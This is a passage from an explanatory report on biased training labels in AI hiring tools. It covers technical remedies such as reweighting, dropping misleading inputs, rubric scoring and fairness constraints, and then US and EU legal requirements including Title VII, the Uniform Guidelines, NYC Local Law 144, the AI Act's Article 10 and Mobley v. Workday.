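Collecting new labels takes time, so some builders try to correct the ones they have. One method, described earlier, uses data from an audit study to decide which callbacks to change. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) presents a method that leaves every label as it is and changes how much each one counts in training.

In the running example, group B has 320 "good" records and 680 "not good" ones. Suppose the employer believes the true share is 40%, as in group A. If the model's only input were the applicant's group, each "good" record from B would have to count 1.42 times as much as a "not good" one. The 320 records would then count as 453, which is 40% of the new total of 1,133. With more inputs, the program finds the weights by repeatedly training a model, comparing the groups' selection rates and adjusting the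 weights until the rates match.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of applicant appears. The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The true labels satisfy the fairness rule that the builder has chosen, such as equal rates of "good" in both groups.
2. The recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they could be while containing that much bias.

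If the rule is equal rates, the second assumption is roughly that recruiters lowered the odds of a "good" verdict by the same factor for everyone in group B. If they mainly rejected people with foreign degrees, the weights would help those applicants too little and the rest of group B too much. If the first assumption is false, as in world 2, the method corrects for an error the recruiters didn't make.

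Jiang and Nachum tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, where the true labels are known. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2", then set the program's target for "2" answers at 10%, the true rate. A model trained on the altered labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels.

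The result is impressive, but the researchers gave the program the true share of group B that is qualified, which an employer doesn't know. In their other tests, on income, credit and crime data, they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so those tests can't show whether the weights brought the models closer to the truth.

### Leave out misleading inputs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when labels are biased, an extra input can make a model worse at predicting true quality, even though it almost always helps the model predict the labels. Builders often take this risk by giving a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones.

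They give an example from policing, in which two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model trained on arrests will rate that person as the greater risk, because the police there will also make more arrests in future.

Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose managers were slow to promote people from group B, so among applicants with two past promotions, those from B would close 55 deals a year and those from A would close 50. The labels are ratings that match deals, except that managers take ten points off group B. The two groups are equally large:

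| Model's inputs | Prediction for A (truth: 50) | Prediction for B (truth: 55) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions and group | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Promotions only | 47.5 | 47.5 | 31.25 |

The model that uses group membership matches the ratings exactly, but the model without it is closer to true quality. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a rule for models in which the extra input has a straight-line effect. A builder should leave the input out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with higher labels but lower true quality, or the reverse.

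The builder can check only half of this condition, because the records show how an input relates to the labels but not to true quality. If the labels contain only random noise, unrelated to any input, the usual advice to include every input is right.

In the running example, removing the club that only group B belongs to leaves the certificate as the model's only input. All 800 certificate holders then score 0.90, and a random draw for 400 interview places gives about 200 to each group. In world 1, everyone chosen is qualified. In world 2, about 40 of the people chosen from B are unqualified, although the tool that used the club would have made no mistakes.

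Dropping inputs can help even if the model still predicts the wrong target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to the health-care data and trained two models to predict patients' costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Regardless of how many places the care programme had, choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

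### A comparison of four remedies

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* compares several ways of restricting what a model can learn about gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel used the experiment described earlier, in which they added bias of a known size to the scores of applicants to a master's program. They then checked which method selected the applicants with the best original scores.

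**Removing gender cues** means replacing names, pronouns and similar wording with neutral text. As described earlier, a model could still tell a man's cleaned application from a woman's in 81.3% of pairs (an AUC of 0.813), so a tool trained on the cleaned text could continue to penalize women. Swapping pronouns would not reveal such a penalty, because the cleaned text has no pronouns.

**Forcing independence from gender** means adjusting the numbers representing each application until none of them correlates with gender. If this worked perfectly, women's share of the admitted class would equal their share of applicants, regardless of qualifications. Suppose 600 women and 400 men apply for 200 places, and the best 200 applicants are 150 women and 50 men. Independence would lead the program to admit about 120 women and 80 men, so 30 women would lose their places to less qualified men. The applicants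 this method picked in the experiment had lower original scores than those the best remedy picked, and some bias remained.

**Averaging over genders** means scoring a male and a female version of every application and combining the two scores. This removes any difference between the versions, even one that made the scores more accurate. In the earlier example about public service, the model gave women 1.2 points and men 0.6, which was correct on average. Weighting the two versions equally gives everyone 0.9, so women as a group get 0.3 points too few. The same thing seems to have happened in the experiment, where the labels were fair. Averaging removed the model's slight tilt towards women, which had apparently made up for missing information, and so penalized women.

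**Scoring applications on expert criteria** worked best. The admissions staff and the researchers listed 396 criteria, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored every application on each criterion, and the prediction model used those scores instead of the full text. Its predictions hardly changed when the researchers switched an applicant's gender. At every level of added bias, the classes it picked were the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

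The criteria still revealed a little about gender, with an AUC of 61.7%. The criteria's advantage fits the theory of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. A model given both the criteria and the full text predicted the biased scores better than a model given only the criteria, but it predicted the original scores worse.

The comparison gives the criteria some advantage, because the staff drew them from the same scoring guide that produced the original scores. A second test partly addresses this problem. The researchers replaced the scores with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses, added bias to the grades, and found that the criteria again picked better students than the full text did. But that test could include only people who had been good enough to enrol.

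All of this evidence comes from one master's program, and the bias was artificial. In the main experiment, the bias depended only on gender, which favors a remedy that hides gender. Real recruiters may instead overvalue a legitimate qualification that men more often have. In the earlier test that rewarded business, economics and engineering majors, Isley, Gaebler and Goel found that the model using the criteria still picked a class with a larger share of women than the model using the full text. But an applicant's major was one of the criteria, so the model using them learned to overvalue those majors, and when the reward was large enough, it picked a weaker class than the full-text model. This was a severe test, because the researchers had removed the usual limit on the weights for those majors.

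An employer could build such a list for sales jobs by asking its best managers what they look for, but it would still need to check how much weight the model gives each item. If "years at a leading firm" counts for more than "met sales targets", the recruiters may have passed on a prejudice about where good salespeople come from. Making the list also takes time and expertise, and any qualification that nobody thinks to include becomes a missing feature.

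### Constrain the outputs

The last option is to leave the labels and inputs alone and require the tool's decisions to follow a rule. The simplest rule is equal selection rates across groups. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines which rules can make a model more accurate when its labels are biased. The most successful was equal opportunity, which requires the model to select, from each group, the same share of the applicants labeled "good" in the training data.

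Suppose that, in a harsher version of world 1, recruiters marked down 240 of the 400 certificate holders in group B. If the program must accept or reject all of them, it will reject them, because that contradicts only 160 of the recruiters' verdicts instead of 240. But it passes everyone in group A who was recorded as "good". Equal opportunity requires it to do the same for group B, which it can do only by correctly passing all 400 certificate holders.

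Requiring equal selection rates would also work here, but it fails if records are missing instead of wrong. Suppose the company had lost those 240 files. Group B would then have 160 qualified people among 760, or 21%, compared with 40% in A. To equalize the rates in these records, the program would have to pass unqualified people from B or reject qualified people from A. Equal opportunity would require neither, since the program could pass everyone recorded as "good" in both groups.

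Blum and Stangl prove that the rule recovers the best possible model under a range of such biases, but only if the two groups are equally qualified and equally easy to predict. The result also requires the recruiters' mistakes to fall at random among B's qualified applicants, and it holds only within limits on label noise and the size of group B. If the 240 people in the example really were unqualified, the same rule would make the program pass all of them.

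*Hiring as Exploration* also tested an output rule that required the racial mix of the conventional model's picks to match that of the applicants. The estimated share of its picks who would be hired fell from 32% to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' picks. The researchers attribute the drop to applying the quota to every 100 applications, which meant the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, even if a batch contained several excellent ones or none. The model with the uncertainty bonus chose more Black and Hispanic applicants overall, but it could take several from one batch and none from the next.

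## What the law asks employers and vendors to show

An employer may have to defend its tool in court, or publish an audit of it, without knowing why the tool scores group B lower. The evidence it must provide depends on the rule. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against job discrimination, and the Uniform Guidelines set out how federal agencies apply it to hiring tests. A separate US law covers age discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly audits, and Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data behind hiring tools.

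| Rule | Selection rates | Validity of the tool | Quality of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Yes, to establish a gap | Yes, once an applicant has shown a gap | Only as evidence about validity or alternatives |
| Uniform Guidelines | Yes | Yes, if there is a gap | Yes, for the performance records used to validate a tool |
| US age discrimination law | Yes, to establish a gap | The employer must show a reasonable factor other than age | Only as evidence |
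| Local Law 144 | Yes | No | No |
| Article 10 | No set ratio | No, although another article covers accuracy | Yes |

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII forbids employers to treat people differently because of their race or sex. It also covers disparate impact, where a rule applied to everyone excludes one group at a higher rate without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

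Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes how a case now proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
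3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose the tool in the running example passes exactly the people recruiters would have recorded as "good". Worlds 1 and 2 then look the same at step 1, because 40% of group A and 32% of group B pass in both.

Step 2 hardly separates the two worlds either. Everyone the tool passes is qualified in both worlds, and only 80 of the 1,280 people it rejects in world 1 are qualified. If someone could measure every applicant's true quality, the correlation between that quality and the tool's decisions would be 0.92 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. Real hiring tests have far lower correlations, so the employer in world 1 could easily show that the tool is related to the job, even though it rejects one in five of group B's qualified applicants.

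The two worlds differ at step 3. In world 1, a tool trained on accurate labels would pass the 80 qualified people from B who were missed, so it would be more accurate and raise the impact ratio to 1.00. In world 2, any tool that passed 80 more people from B would pass people who can't do the job. An applicant in world 1 could therefore win at this step, but only with evidence from outside the archive, such as blind regrading or work samples, and the employer holds most of the material needed to produce it.

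### The Justice Department's narrower reading

The Office of Legal Counsel wants all three steps to be harder for applicants. In its view, applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. It says courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and reject only irrational or arbitrary practices. It also says an alternative must be equally effective, and that the employer should win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

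The argument for this reading is that fear of liability pushes employers to choose people by race. The opinion's main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself illegal discrimination.

That is a serious objection to equalizing selection rates without finding out why they differ, but a weaker one to replacing bad labels in order to judge each applicant more accurately. Under the opinion's reading, though, an employer in world 1 would have little legal reason to check its labels. Copying experienced recruiters is a plausible way to choose salespeople, so the tool would pass step 2 without any study.

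The DOJ opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private lawsuits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). Courts can also disagree with it.

### Performance measures, samples and unfair tests

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in one of a few other ways. The employer can use a vendor's validity study if the jobs are similar enough, but it remains responsible for complying. Promotional literature, testimonials and the number of other companies using the tool don't count as evidence of validity.

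One way to validate a tool is to show that its scores predict job performance. The guidelines set three separate, easily confused requirements for such a study.

**Bias in performance measures.** The employer has to consider whether its measure of performance is biased, both when choosing the measure and when applying it. It should develop managers' rating forms and instructions carefully because opinions can be biased. It must examine every measure for "freedom from factors which would unfairly alter scores" of any group, especially when groups' measured performance differs significantly. Managers' judgements also have to be independent of the tool's scores. Otherwise a manager might rate a new hire higher because she scored 90, and the tool would seem to have predicted her success.

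The rule applies to counts as well as opinions. An employer can use production rate, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it shows that the measure is important to the job, but it still has to check the measure for bias. Managers' bias can affect these counts, as in the French supermarket study, where it changed how often minority cashiers came to work.

The study's sample should, as far as feasible, resemble the candidates normally available for the job, including in race, sex and ethnicity. This requirement covers who is in the sample, not whether their labels are right, so world 1's archive would meet it.

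A test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower without a matching difference in measured job performance, which is a form of differential prediction. On accurate performance data, a hiring tool is unfair if its score gap comes from biased labels and fair if the gap reflects real differences, but biased performance ratings can hide which is true.

The duty to investigate unfairness falls mainly on test developers and on employers with many people in the same job. Nobody has to hire extra people to make a study possible, so the guidelines would not require the 200 random hires that could distinguish biased labels from real differences. According to the guidelines, a test can also wrongly appear unfair in a study if one group's scores cover an unusually narrow range, as may happen when the company has hired only top scorers.

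An employer that finds unfairness can revise the tool, replace it, or change how it uses the scores so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. Congress restricted the last option in 1991, when it banned adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a tool underrates everyone in group B by ten points, the employer can't add ten points to their scores, but it could retrain the tool on better labels or remove a misleading input.

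The guidelines' usual statistical standard is a relationship that would arise by chance no more than one time in 20. A study of 10,000 employees would generally meet it with a correlation of 0.02, although such a tool would be nearly useless for telling good applicants from bad ones. The guidelines therefore call for close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the tool has a large adverse impact. They also require more evidence for ranking applicants than for using a pass mark, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. Ranking can have a large effect, as it did with the screener that gave all 400 interview places to group A.

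These requirements cover the records an employer uses to validate a tool, which may not be the labels the tool learned from. For example, a vendor could train a model on recruiters' callback decisions and validate it on sales figures. The validation study would then have to show that the sales figures were fair, and the callback decisions would matter only through their effect on the model's scores.

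### The planned rescission

The EEOC intends to withdraw the guidelines in two parts. A final rule, projected for November 2026, would withdraw only the interpretive parts, including the standards for validity studies. Law360 last reported that the rule was at the White House for review. It would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records of selection rates and validation. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that existing rules stay in force until the agency completes the process.

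The EEOC has given little explanation beyond noting that the guidelines are older than the 1991 law. Seyfarth also reports that the agency plans to rely as little as possible on disparate impact in its own enforcement. Applicants may therefore have to bring cases that the EEOC would once have brought for them.

DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that on June 24 the White House's regulatory office extended the EEOC's authority for this record-keeping requirement to June 30, 2029. Employers can use these records to calculate selection rates by group, so without them even the first step of a case would be harder.

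Withdrawing the guidelines would not remove the three steps from Title VII. Congress never gave the EEOC power to write binding rules on what counts as discrimination under that law, and the agency's regulatory plan describes its authority to issue binding Title VII regulations as limited to procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). Employers would lose an agreed method of proving that a tool is job-related. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will keep using that method anyway. Some probably will, because its requirements draw on professional testing standards that exist apart from the guidelines.

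The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations in a rule that took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM still requires agencies to use job-related procedures based on sound job analysis, so part of the guidelines' substance remains in force for federal hiring.

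### New York City's audit

Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Any minimum would give the same result in both worlds of the running example, because the ratio is 0.80 in each. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.00 but would be useless for finding good salespeople.

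The audit can still reveal a gap that the employer had not noticed, and publishing the results gives applicants a figure they could not have calculated themselves. But the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so a tool could reject most applicants over 50 without any sign of this in the published results.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 10 governs the data that the provider, usually the vendor, uses to train, validate and test that software. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the tool's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom employers will use the tool.

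World 1's archive would again count as representative. Whether it is free of errors is harder to decide, because the Act doesn't define "error". A vendor could argue that an error is a recording mistake, such as entering a verdict of "good" as "not good". The archive has no mistakes of this kind, since the recruiters did reject those 80 people.

The reference to the intended purpose supports a broader reading. If the purpose is to find people who will sell well, "not good" is the wrong label for someone who would have sold well, even if the database recorded that label correctly. The purpose would matter much less if the only concern were copying mistakes. Even on the broader reading, the phrase "to the best extent possible" would probably protect a vendor that had seriously tried to get accurate labels and could not.

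A vendor can't escape the problem by winning this argument, because Article 10 also requires it to:

- state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce any such bias.

The requirement to state assumptions is especially useful for finding the source of a gap. A vendor that trained on callbacks would have to state that it treats a callback as a sign of a good worker, and an investigator could then ask for evidence of that. The Act's preamble also warns that bias can be inherent in historical data, so records of biased decisions don't comply merely because they are accurate. A vendor that never checked for bias would be in breach even in world 2, where a check would have found nothing wrong with the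 labels.

The Act doesn't specify which tests a vendor must run. To meet the purpose of the rule, a vendor would need evidence from outside its archive, such as blind regrading. The vendor may also need to know applicants' ethnicity. European privacy law usually protects this data, but the Act allows providers to use it under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

These duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027, so a vendor has to check the amended Act for the date that applies.

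### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a California federal court in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

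In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. Lin accepted that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective, and in July extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought. Workday has reportedly asked the court to break up the collective, with a hearing due in March 2027. None of the 2024 and 2025 rulings decided whether the tools are biased.

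The dispute over the Uniform Guidelines has little direct bearing on the age claim, because the guidelines don't cover age and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age cases out of its opinion. Two federal appeals courts have held that the disparate impact rule in the age law protects employees and not applicants, although Lin has let the applicants' claims proceed. An employer can also defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to show that no better alternative existed. Age claims therefore lack the step at which worlds 1 and 2 differ most clearly under Title VII.

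Label quality could still matter to that defense. Suppose a model learned from recruiters who preferred recent graduates because they wanted younger staff. Workday might argue that the model relied on similarity to past hires, which sounds like a factor other than age. Evidence that age had influenced those hires would undermine that argument.

Documents from the case could show what each model learned to predict, whose decisions or performance supplied the labels, and whether anyone checked the scores against later job performance. They could also affect whether the applicants can proceed as a collective. If one model scored everyone, evidence about its labels would apply to all of them. If each employer's tool learned from that employer's own records, some labels might be biased and others not, which would help Workday argue that the applicants' cases are too different to try together.

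Workday's files alone may not show whether any gap reflects a real difference. The employers hold the performance records, and those records cover only the people they hired. The applicants' lawyers could take a sample of rejected applications, remove the graduation dates and other signs of age, and have new reviewers judge them against each job's requirements.
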